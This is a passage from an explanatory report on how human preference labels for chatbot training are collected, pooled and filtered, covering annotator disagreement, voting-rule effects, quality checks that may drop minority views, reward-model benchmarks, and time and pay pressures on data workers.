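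The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes, allowing several per pair. Answer length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Underspecified prompts accounted for 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the answers, which one annotator may have missed or thought less serious, accounted for 14% and 24%. The researchers concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error.

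Their method supports the weaker conclusion that people could reasonably disagree about most of these pairs, but carelessness wasn't among the ten causes. When one answer is much longer, the split could come from a difference in taste or from an annotator who didn't finish reading.

Annotators' own explanations may not reveal much about why they chose as they did. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons NVIDIA's annotators wrote for their choices, looking for factors beyond the qualities the project already scored. Only 5.9% of the explanations mentioned stylistic factors. NVIDIA credits its instruction to judge substance over style, but annotators who have read that instruction may also cite substance even when style influenced their choice.

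*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two answers before choosing between them. Those who agreed were more likely to have re-read text, which suggests that some disagreement comes from too little care. But those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the answers at least twice, which looks more like indecision than haste.

Some differences between annotators are also stable. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four people who labelled pairs of sentences and explained each decision. With the influence of the sentences' content reduced, a classifier could tell which of the four had produced a single label and explanation 57% of the time, against 25% by chance. With 50 examples averaged together, it was right 96% of the time. Writing habits, such as longer explanations, account for some of this,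 so the result doesn't prove that people's values are stable. But the four also used the labels in different proportions, which is hard to explain if they were interchangeable and only made occasional mistakes.

### When annotators have no settled preference

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF annotators do the same, especially when judging harm, political neutrality or other contested qualities.

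One test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. With only three pairs, this rate could depend heavily on how the requests were worded.

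They also examined *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a collection of chatbot ratings from 1,500 people, and found 44 cases where someone had scored an identical answer at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They attributed 25 of these to the lack of any real preference, including one where a person scored a simple greeting 10, 50 and 100, and another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. This split is less informative than it looks because the researchers classified the cases by content, counting a shift on a greeting as no preference and a shift on a controversial question as a preference formed on the spot.

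In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, so this inconsistency is not random error. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Part of that link could be arithmetic, however, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. A filter for consistency may therefore also remove people who are just more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

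The form of the question also affects annotators' judgments. Bansal and colleagues collected both direct choices and separate scores out of seven for the same 500 pairs of answers. The two methods gave conflicting results in 58% of cases, counting those where only one method produced a tie. Annotators tended to give detailed answers higher scores, but to favour accuracy when they compared two answers side by side. A lab that switches formats could therefore teach its model a different priority even if it keeps the same annotators.

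### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice can also create disagreement between people who would have accepted either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject answers instead of choosing a winner. For each of 107 prompts based on contested topics from Malaysian websites, three participants judged three answers. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers each had the approval of two or more participants.

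The paper's introductory example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer 1957 refers to the Federation of Malaya, while 1963 refers to the formation of Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. If a lab keeps only the most popular answer, it loses the other reading.

The 79% mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers. They accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. So the figure alone doesn't show that different cultural perspectives lay behind the choices; the evidence for that comes from the participants' written reasons. Keeping only one winner per prompt can also exaggerate differences in support. When the researchers did this, breaking ties arbitrarily, the answers in one position won 57 prompts and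 those in another won 14, although they had majority support on 79 and 73 prompts respectively.

### What happens when a lab pools the labels

Suppose 60 out of 100 people slightly prefer the short ibuprofen answer, A, and 40 strongly prefer the full page, B. Suppose also that getting their preferred answer instead of the other is worth one point to each person in the larger group and five to each person in the smaller one. A would then provide 60 points and B would provide 200. But each person supplies one label of equal weight, so A wins 60 to 40 and the reward model gives it the higher score.

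*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which saves the majority a little time but makes poorer students miss information they need to pay for college.

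The same paper proves more generally that a reward model trained on feedback from people with different preferences ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, with every pair of answers compared equally often.

Adding a two-page answer, C, shows the effect. The 60% group prefers shorter answers, so it ranks them A, B, C. The 40% group wants detail but finds two pages excessive, so it ranks them B, C, A.

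| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, three sentences | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, one page | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C, two pages | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, even though 60% of people prefer A to B. If the lab had left out C, A would have come first. The ranking therefore depends partly on which other answers the lab shows annotators, and thus on which models it uses to generate them.

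*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda counts, which can reject an option that beats every rival head to head. B is arguably the better outcome here, though, because nobody ranks it last. A Borda count can find a compromise that a simple majority would miss. But a lab gets this rule by default and may not know it is using a voting rule.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling annotators' comparisons ranks answers by their average benefit when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition is plausible for small differences in taste, but it fails for something like the Pell Grant, which matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many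 it has.

Many labs ask annotators how strongly they prefer one answer over another, but the replies are hard to compare. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from Scale AI mostly called one answer "better", while those from another vendor, Translated, more often gave slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to make stronger judgements. Translated's prompts may also have been easier, so that the answers differed less. If the vendor is the cause, a reward model that used these strengths would give more weight to Scale's annotators.

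Scoring each answer separately also shows how strongly people prefer one to another, but they may agree less on scores than on direct comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators judged the aesthetic quality of images. At least four agreed on 65.6% of direct comparisons, but only 52.7% of the comparisons implied by their separate ratings.

### Does it matter who the annotators are?

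InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different group of raters would have produced a different model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

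The researchers then trained seven small language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by 4.9 points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised them by 4.6 points. Another language model did the scoring, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

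This is direct evidence that the make-up of a workforce can affect a model's behaviour. But the effects are small, even with prompts chosen to bring out differences over gender and answers from a model without safety training. They might be smaller still on everyday requests.

Ali and colleagues found that how they combined conflicting ratings made a bigger difference than whose ratings they used. Compared with no training, keeping every rating cut toxicity by 0.242, taking the majority vote cut it by 0.158, and using only the items on which all raters agreed cut it by 0.039. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

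Much of this could be explained more simply by the amount of training data. Raters gave differing scores to 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set must have been small, and a model trained on less data will usually change less. Two other methods are easier to compare because each leaves one rating per answer. Picking one person's rating cut toxicity by 0.146, and averaging everyone's cut it by 0.229. Averaging preserves some of the minority's influence, but it also cancels random error, and the experiment can't show which of these helped.

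PRISM would allow a broader test. Its participants include samples matched to the UK and US censuses, and it links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Participants had no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so the dataset is useful for studying what people want from a chatbot. It is less useful for predicting a vendor's labels, because a vendor's annotators follow written instructions.

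### Pooling and its alternatives

Labs have good reasons to pool annotators' judgments. A chatbot has to give some answer to the ibuprofen question, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. Pooling also reduces random error. If three annotators each have an independent 80% chance of spotting a factual mistake, a majority of them will spot it about 90% of the time. Giving strong preferences more weight could let a small group with extreme views dictate the model's behaviour.

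An alternative is to keep a single model but record where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that training an ordinary reward model on every vote did not achieve this, although in principle the model should learn to give nearly equal scores to answers that split opinion. On MultiPref, training on all votes instead of the majority's choice lowered the model's average confidence from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed, but did not make it better at identifying pairs where they disagreed. AI feedback has the same weakness, since a language model acting as judge picked a winner on 74% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of pairs with high agreement.

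They built a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. It predicted annotators' choices as accurately as standard reward models did. Given one contested pair and one that annotators agreed on, it identified the contested pair about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, while the standard models did slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The improvement is too small for a lab to rely on the model alone to find contested pairs.

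Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a similar method on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They used Anthropic data in which annotators had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreaks. Their best version cut this to 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. That version scored each answer by the low end of its predicted range, which penalises answers that do well under one set of instructions and badly under the other. Predicting the range didn't make the reward model safer by itself. When they used the average of the range instead, the model preferred the harmful answer for 32% of jailbreaks, more than the standard model did.

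Both teams evaluated reward models, not chat models trained with them. The conflict in the jailbreak test also came from two sets of instructions, so it is stronger evidence about mixing guidelines than about mixing annotators.

A lab could instead train separate models for different groups, or one model that adapts to the user's group, as Ouyang and colleagues suggested. Either approach requires knowing which group a user belongs to, and the group might not predict the user's preferences well. Within each of the six groups that Ali and colleagues used for training, agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. A model trained for women or for conservatives would still pool the choices of people who often disagree.

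## What do layers of quality checks keep, and what do they discard?

Before a lab pools its labels, the lab and its vendor discard some of them, sometimes including everything a particular annotator produced. NVIDIA has been unusually open about this. *HelpSteer2* reports that its vendor, Scale AI, and its own researchers together excluded about half of the annotations they collected. Some of the excluded annotations were surely careless, but some probably came from people who read both answers properly and disagreed with their colleagues. Most checks can't distinguish carelessness from considered disagreement, because they compare a label with somebody else's judgement and count a mismatch as a fault.

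| Check | What it compares | What happens if they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | an applicant's answers with the researchers' answers | the vendor or lab doesn't hire the applicant |
| Gold question | an annotator's answer with one fixed in advance | the annotator may lose a bonus or the job |
| Reviewer | a label with the reviewer's own judgement | the reviewer corrects or rejects the label |
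| Consensus rule | several annotators' labels for the same pair | the outlying label drops out |
| Vendor's audit | an annotator's whole record with other people's | the vendor removes the person and their labels |
| Lab's filter | the surviving labels with each other or with a reward model | the lab drops the pair or reverses the label |

Projects combine these checks in different ways, and few use all of them.

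### Entry tests

For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked applicants to flag prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political material. Applicants also ranked answers to customers' prompts. OpenAI measured how often each applicant's flags and rankings agreed with those of its researchers. Applicants also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and OpenAI scored the replies out of seven. It looked for about 75% agreement on both flags and rankings and a writing score of six, but treated these as soft cut-offs.

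A 75% cut-off is demanding, given that researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarisation project agreed with each other 73% of the time. The tasks differ, but a cut-off so close to the researchers' own rate makes it hard for careful applicants with different priorities to pass. OpenAI said it couldn't legally hire by demographic background, so it asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging.

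It isn't clear how much the test narrowed the workforce, since contractors who never took it agreed with each other at least as often as those who did. But annotators can agree with each other without agreeing with the researchers, so the test could still have moved the labels towards the researchers' views.

Other entry requirements concern skill more than opinion. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering work experience for code, and fluency for tasks in other natural languages. These requirements should reduce factual mistakes without directly rewarding them for sharing NVIDIA's tastes.

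Rejected applicants produce no labels, so later agreement rates don't reflect how they would have labeled. Outsiders can seldom reconstruct how annotators were selected. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with an answer fixed in advance, which the vendor mixes into ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good one needs a nearly certain answer and must look like every other task. If people could reasonably choose either answer, a miss doesn't show that the annotator was careless. Annotators who can spot the question can work carefully on it alone.

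To find suitable questions, they run a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and select the pairs it is most confident about. They suggest using a few dozen to about a hundred, and having experts check the selection. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the reward model matched the recorded choice on more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence.

They then tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Each person saw nine pairs of answers and picked the safer answer in each pair. Two of the pairs were gold questions. For half the participants, the gold questions looked ordinary. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys. With ordinary-looking gold questions, people who answered both correctly scored 92.2% on the other seven pairs,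 and people who missed at least one scored 81.1%. With the explicit instruction, the scores were 90.3% and 83.3%.

The ordinary-looking questions separated people who passed from people who failed by 11 points, and the instructions separated them by 7. That 4-point difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because each version produced only 315 answers to the other pairs. Even with the most favorable split between people who passed and failed, the sampling error on the difference would be about 5 points. The seven other pairs also had clear answers, so the experiment didn't test whether gold questions identify people who work carefully when the choice is close.

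A reward model's confidence also doesn't reliably show whether people agree. Zhang and colleagues tested the same Skywork model that supplied the gold questions. Its average confidence was 84% on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner and 76% on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The most extreme scores may be more trustworthy than these averages, but unless an expert checks the gold questions, some could penalise people for a legitimate preference. If careful annotators disagreed with one gold answer in ten, only 12% would get 20 in a row right. A vendor would have to allow some misses, which would also let some careless annotators through.

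Gold questions can expose annotators who always pick the longer answer, but only if the shorter answer is often correct. A vendor that picks its gold questions at random will reproduce whatever advantage long answers already have. It would do better to choose a set in which the shorter answer is correct at least half the time.

### What a reviewer can detect

For most preference labels, a reviewer can only check whether they would have made the same choice. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues work out how much this comparison reveals about how careful the annotator was.

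Suppose a careful annotator picks the first answer with probability $p$, and the expert picks it with probability $q$. They agree if both pick the first or both pick the second, which happens with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. As before, the annotator is careful on a share $\eta$ of items and flips a coin on the rest, where agreement is 50%. Putting these together gives

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

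The number $c$ measures how strongly the two people's preferences agree. It is close to 1 when both nearly always choose the same answer, close to 0 when either has little preference, and negative when they favor different answers.

| Kind of item | $p$ | $q$ | Always careful | Careful on 70% | Always flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.95 | 90.5% | 78.4% | 50% |
| Close | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.0% | 51.4% | 50% |
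| Annotator holds a minority view | 0.3 | 0.7 | 42.0% | 44.4% | 50% |

The check works well on clear items. On close ones, a perfectly careful annotator's agreement rate is only two points higher than that of one who flips a coin, so the expert would need a very large sample to detect the difference. The bottom row is worse because agreement falls as the annotator takes more care. An annotator who prefers full explanations but works under a reviewer who likes short answers would get a better record by flipping a coin, and a still better one by guessing what the reviewer wants.

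The error in estimating $\eta$ is inversely proportional to $|c|\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of items the expert inspects. The close items in the table ($c = 0.04$) therefore require more than 400 times as many inspections as the clear ones ($c = 0.81$) for the same precision.

Liu and colleagues estimated how many items per annotator a checker must inspect to tell a fully careful annotator from one who was careful on, say, 80% or 90% of items. They did this for four public datasets, using existing preference data and reward models to approximate how people would split on each pair. For PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, inspecting about 100 to 500 items per annotator reduced the combined risk of failing a careful annotator and passing a careless one to a reasonable level. Skywork required far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

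Those figures are a best case, since the calculation assumes the expert knows how the whole population would split on every pair. Liu and colleagues imagine an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week. A lab that had experts check several hundred of those could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, though it would still need a way to check their work.

Many annotators don't produce enough work for such a test. *HelpSteer2* kept three annotations for each of 21,362 responses, or about 64,000. If that was half of the annotations collected, its roughly 1,000 annotators rated an average of about 130 responses each, or 65 pairs. Even a reviewer who checked every rating would have had too little evidence to judge the average annotator reliably.

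Reviews can still be useful. A reviewer can correct a misread fact in a single label without judging the annotator, and annotators may take more care if they expect a check. Reviews become dangerous when a vendor turns a few dozen agreements and disagreements into a score and uses it to decide which annotators to keep.

### Asking the same person twice

Liu and colleagues propose comparing annotators with themselves. The vendor repeats some pairs later in the work and checks whether the person makes the same choice. Their formula for the chance of a match is

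$$P(\text{same answer}) = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that someone who is paying attention still has to guess on the repeat. With $\delta = 0.1$, a careful annotator gives the same answer 95% of the time, someone careful on 80% of items does so 86% of the time, and someone who only flips coins manages 50%.

This formula doesn't use the expert's opinion, so a careful person with a minority view passes as easily as anyone else. The vendor also doesn't have to pay for an expert. In the researchers' calculations, the method needed fewer checks than the best possible expert review over a wide range of conditions, and its advantage was greatest for PKU, where most pairs were close calls.

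Repeating items to see whether annotators make the same choice doesn't catch consistent shortcuts. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will match on every repeat and beat the careful annotator's 95%. The model of annotator behavior doesn't account for such a person because it assumes that careless people choose at random. Someone who remembers their first choice can also pass without thinking again.

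The assumption that $\delta$ is small may fail too, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that people contradicted their own scores. Their more consistent annotators were also harsher, so a check that favors consistent annotators might unintentionally make a model more cautious.

Using repeated pairs and gold questions together would cover more cases than using either alone. Repeated pairs can catch annotators who choose at random without penalizing unusual preferences, and gold questions on which the shorter answer is clearly correct can catch those who simply pick the longer answer.

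### Comparing annotators with each other

When several people label the same pair, a vendor can score each annotator by how often they agree with the rest and remove the lowest scorers, without needing an expert or a gold answer. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three methods of this kind on data that still included people the original researchers had identified as spammers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable: one in which 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and a survey of 207 crowdworkers about their own work.

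The methods were most accurate on the first dataset when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of annotators. On the survey, none of them did better than removing nobody. When they removed more than about 5%, the average rating moved away from that of the genuine annotators, because the methods were removing people who disagreed. But a 5% limit would remove only six of the 123 people in the first dataset, which contained 19 known spammers, so at least 13 would remain.

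The researchers also found that the methods miss so many spammers because most gave answers much like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, while the methods are better at finding random answers. When Fleisig and colleagues simulated annotators who always gave the most common answer, most methods struggled to find them because they agreed with many people. This is direct evidence that shared error can survive a check based on agreement, although the data were ratings and survey responses, not choices between two chatbot answers.

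Traditional methods of estimating competence can make good annotators with different views look incompetent. Better statistics may reduce this problem. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method that looks for systematic disagreement between groups before estimating each annotator's competence. In simulations, its competence estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, and it did about equally well for majority and minority annotators. But the method needs enough minority annotators on each item, and its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as the simulated spam rate rose to 25%.

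Agreement can also decide which labels are kept for a single pair. For *HelpSteer2*, three people first scored each response for helpfulness. If their scores differed by more than two points, Scale brought in two more people, and NVIDIA kept the three scores closest to each other. Responses had an average of 3.41 annotators, which implies that about a fifth needed the two extra people.

NVIDIA applied the same rule to direct comparisons, keeping the three closest labels on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Suppose two annotators give the ibuprofen answers −3 because the second misstates the drug interaction, and three give them +1 because they slightly prefer the second's tone. The average of all five is −0.6, which rounds to a slight preference for the first answer. But the three closest labels are all +1, so the rule discards the labels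 from the two people who spotted the mistake and records a unanimous preference for the second answer. Such cases may be rare, but they can't be detected from the final label.

This rule helps explain the high agreement that NVIDIA reports after filtering. If five people choose between A and B by flipping coins, at least three must match, so keeping the three closest labels would produce perfect agreement from random choices. NVIDIA's finer scale and its use of only three annotators on many pairs make the effect smaller. Even so, *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after NVIDIA removed outliers and pairs with widely spread labels, and to 0.878 after it removed near-ties, all without annotators changing any judgements.

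### How several checks add up

Scale audited *HelpSteer2* with automated checks and at least two human reviews of each annotation. Scale also removed the work of annotators whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. NVIDIA doesn't report how many annotators this affected or how much of the excluded half each check removed.

Quality checks can shrink a minority's share of annotators even when all the applicants are careful. Suppose, for example, that 30% of careful applicants prefer detailed medical answers and 70% prefer short ones. Each applicant must pass four checks: an entry test, gold questions, a reviewer's score and an audit. Each check passes 95% of the majority and 80% of the minority. Of every 100 applicants, about 57 from the majority and 12 from the minority remain, so the minority's share falls from 30% to 18%.

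If the lab then takes the majority vote of three randomly chosen annotators, the detailed answer wins only 8% of the time. The log-odds in favour of the short answer have risen from 0.85 to 2.4. No single check looks severe, and the final labels would show high agreement.

These pass rates are guesses, and nobody has published the real ones. With well-chosen gold questions, the two groups might pass at nearly the same rate. The calculation also leaves out careless annotators, whom the checks are meant to remove. A vendor could measure the trade-off by keeping the labels of everyone it removes and checking whether those labels lean in a particular direction.

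### The lab's own filter

The lab can filter again after delivery. For *HelpSteer2*, NVIDIA dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which the three remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. According to the paper, such differences can come from individual preferences as well as from misunderstanding the task. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA again dropped 10% of tasks because their labels varied widely, then excluded the 22% of samples whose average label rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs.

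HelpSteer3-Preference follows similar rules, but it also removes a pair if any annotator says that neither response is valid. One annotator can therefore remove a comparison by rejecting both responses, but if they object only to the one the majority prefers, their label may be discarded as an outlier.

Removing near-ties makes sense if the lab wants to know which answer is better, but it hides how divided the annotators were. In experiments by Ali and colleagues, training on coarser labels reduced toxicity less. Five-point ratings cut it by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for two-point ones. Because the two-point version left out neutral ratings, part of its disadvantage may come from having less data.

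A lab can also use a reward model to filter preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how Skywork AI reduced 40 million preference pairs to 26 million. People and language models first relabelled a smaller pool over eight rounds, accumulating about a million pairs. Skywork then trained one reward model on all the labels that people had verified, and another on labels that language models had produced with human examples as a guide. It checked the remaining pairs against these models and further AI labelling, and broadly kept those whose original labels agreed.

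Skywork treats a label that conflicts with the reward model as a likely mistake. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) instead keeps conflicting pairs to train a reward model for a minority's preferences, and discards pairs on which a general reward model already agrees with the minority's label. This preserves the group's distinctive preferences, but it would also keep the group's random errors and make its preferences look more unusual than they are. The right filter depends on why the label and the model disagree, which neither method establishes from the conflict alone.

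### Does filtering improve reward models?

Skywork's results on standard benchmarks are strong. The table compares the percentage scores of its 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the 26 million selected pairs, with those of INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model that had the best average among earlier open reward models.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | INF-ORM | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
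| RewardBench | chat, safety and reasoning | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench v2 | harder questions, including facts and exact instructions | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| PPE Preference | people's actual choices | 64.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | answers that are clearly right or wrong | 64.4 | 83.4 |
| RMB | picking the most helpful or harmless answer | 70.5 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | judging substance despite differences in style | 75.4 | 92.8 |
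| JudgeBench | difficult knowledge, reasoning, maths and code | 70.2 | 80.0 |

Skywork's experiments suggest that the selection caused much of the gain. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding filtered pairs improved it steadily. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs and putting them back into training raised the final average from 85.8% to 88.6%, which would be surprising if most of those labels had been right.

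This evidence applies less directly to human annotators than it first appears to. Skywork put every pair that people had originally labelled into the smaller first stage, so most of the 14 million discarded pairs probably carried labels from other sources, such as language models. Reversing them would then have mainly corrected machine labels.

The first stage is more relevant. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 when people also had notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools. Better checking of facts and code is a likely reason. If so, a lab could get much of the benefit by giving annotators more help, without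 removing those who disagree.

In NVIDIA's results, the most heavily filtered dataset, HelpSteer2, had an advantage on only one of two parts of a benchmark called RewardBench. The *HelpSteer2* paper compares four versions of the same Llama 3 model, each trained on a different dataset. On the main part, the version trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, compared with 79.1% for Open Assistant, 73.9% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 66.1% for the original HelpSteer. On the optional part, which draws on older human-preference datasets, HelpSteer2 scored 66.5%, compared with 66.7% for Open Assistant, 68.8% for HH-RLHF and 67.7% for HelpSteer.

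The older datasets are noisy, and some of their test questions resemble HH-RLHF's training data, so those scores don't prove that filtering failed. The four training sets also differ in their prompts and answers. NVIDIA didn't train a matching model on the labels it had removed, which would have isolated the filter's effect.

Wang and colleagues stopped using the main part of RewardBench for HelpSteer3-Preference because the best models scored above 95% and the formatting of some questions revealed the answer. They used RM-Bench and JudgeBench instead, where their best models scored 82.4% and 73.7% respectively, about 10 points above earlier reward models.

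### Could these benchmarks detect lost minority views?

Most of these benchmarks label one answer as better and check whether the reward model scores it higher. This is a sensible way to test mathematics or code, but it can't show whether a model has lost the information that 30% of people prefer a different style of medical answer, because the benchmark doesn't record their preference.

PPE Preference comes closer, since it uses people's actual choices. But a model gets the highest score on it by always picking the answer most people chose. In the example with four checks, a reward model trained on the original applicants' labels would give the short answer a 70% chance of winning, and one trained on the filtered labels would give it 92%. Both rank the short answer first, so they have the same accuracy. A chat model trained to the exact solution with $\beta = 1$ would favour the short answer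 by about 2 to 1 with the first reward model and 11 to 1 with the second.

The ties section of RewardBench v2 tests whether a model gives similar scores to several correct answers. Skywork's model scored 81.2%, compared with 74.1% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size and 86.2% for INF-ORM, which it beat on the benchmark as a whole. A question having several correct answers isn't the same as people wanting different things, so the result only hints at how the model handles differing preferences.

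A test could collect several people's votes on each pair and compare the reward model's predicted probability with the split in votes. It would also report accuracy separately for people whom the checks had removed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found signs of the problem in a hate-speech dataset, where models trained on majority labels seemed most overconfident on contested posts. The paper covers one dataset and one family of models, and it presents the extension to RLHF reward models as an untested hypothesis.

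## What do time limits and pay rules do to annotators' judgements?

Before a reviewer sees a label, the annotator has already decided how much of each answer to read and whether to look anything up. Time limits and pay rules affect that decision. Many vendors set an average estimated time (AET), which is how long they expect a typical task to take, and combine it with pay by the hour or by the task. The rules differ mainly in who bears the cost when a comparison turns out to be hard. Suppose an annotator could settle the ibuprofen question by spending five extra minutes checking how the two drugs interact:

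| Rule | What the annotator loses by spending five extra minutes |
|---|---|
| Hourly pay, no speed target | nothing, because the vendor or the lab pays for the time |
| Hourly pay with a speed target | no pay at first, but a slow record could cost them the job |
| Piece rate (a fixed sum per task) | what they could have earned on the next task |
| Pay capped at the estimated time | pay for every minute past the estimate |
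| Task that expires | pay for the whole task, if the timer runs out |

Vendors also use bonuses and suspensions. These can reward annotators for spending an extra five minutes on a task if they depend on accuracy, or punish them for it if they depend on speed.

### What US data workers report

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them between April and July 2025. AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises staff and contractors at Google's parent company, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. Some 69% of respondents had to meet AETs, and more than half of those felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% said they sometimes skipped a task or passed it on for this reason, including 33% who did so every week.

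In the interviews, workers described stricter rules. A worker at Telus had five minutes of paid time to review a YouTube video that could last three hours. If the review took ten minutes, the worker said, Telus paid for five, which halves the hourly rate. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for contractors, said that some tasks expired after an hour and paid nothing to anyone who hadn't finished. Another Outlier project gave people two hours to make a model misbehave and paid them nothing if it didn't. Someone with ten minutes left on that task has a strong reason to report a doubtful case as misbehaviour.

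A contractor on GlobalLogic's projects for Google said she checked facts all day with five minutes per task, and that the company monitored her times closely. A colleague recalled a manager telling raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company hadn't yet won the project. Others linked the pressure to layoffs. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, a summary of a WIRED investigation, reported that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 contractors on a Google project within two months. Some of them alleged that the company was retaliating against people who had tried to organise.

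Fear of suspension could make annotators more careful, but only if they know what the vendor measures. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay, and only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. A timer is always on the screen, so annotators who are unsure what else the vendor measures will probably focus on it.

The union tested the questions on its members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond. If 30% of workers with time targets found them too short, and those people were three times as likely as the rest to respond, they would make up 56% of the responses. The survey is therefore good evidence that these rules exist at several large vendors and that dozens of people struggled with them, but it can't show how common the problem is. Respondents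 also included search raters and content moderators, and the published figures don't separate them from people who compare chatbot answers.

### Three minutes to check an answer

*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished by Fortune, described internal documents and interviews with six contract workers. According to the documents, workers had as little as three minutes to check an answer. Workers without specialist training assessed answers on subjects including medication doses and state laws.

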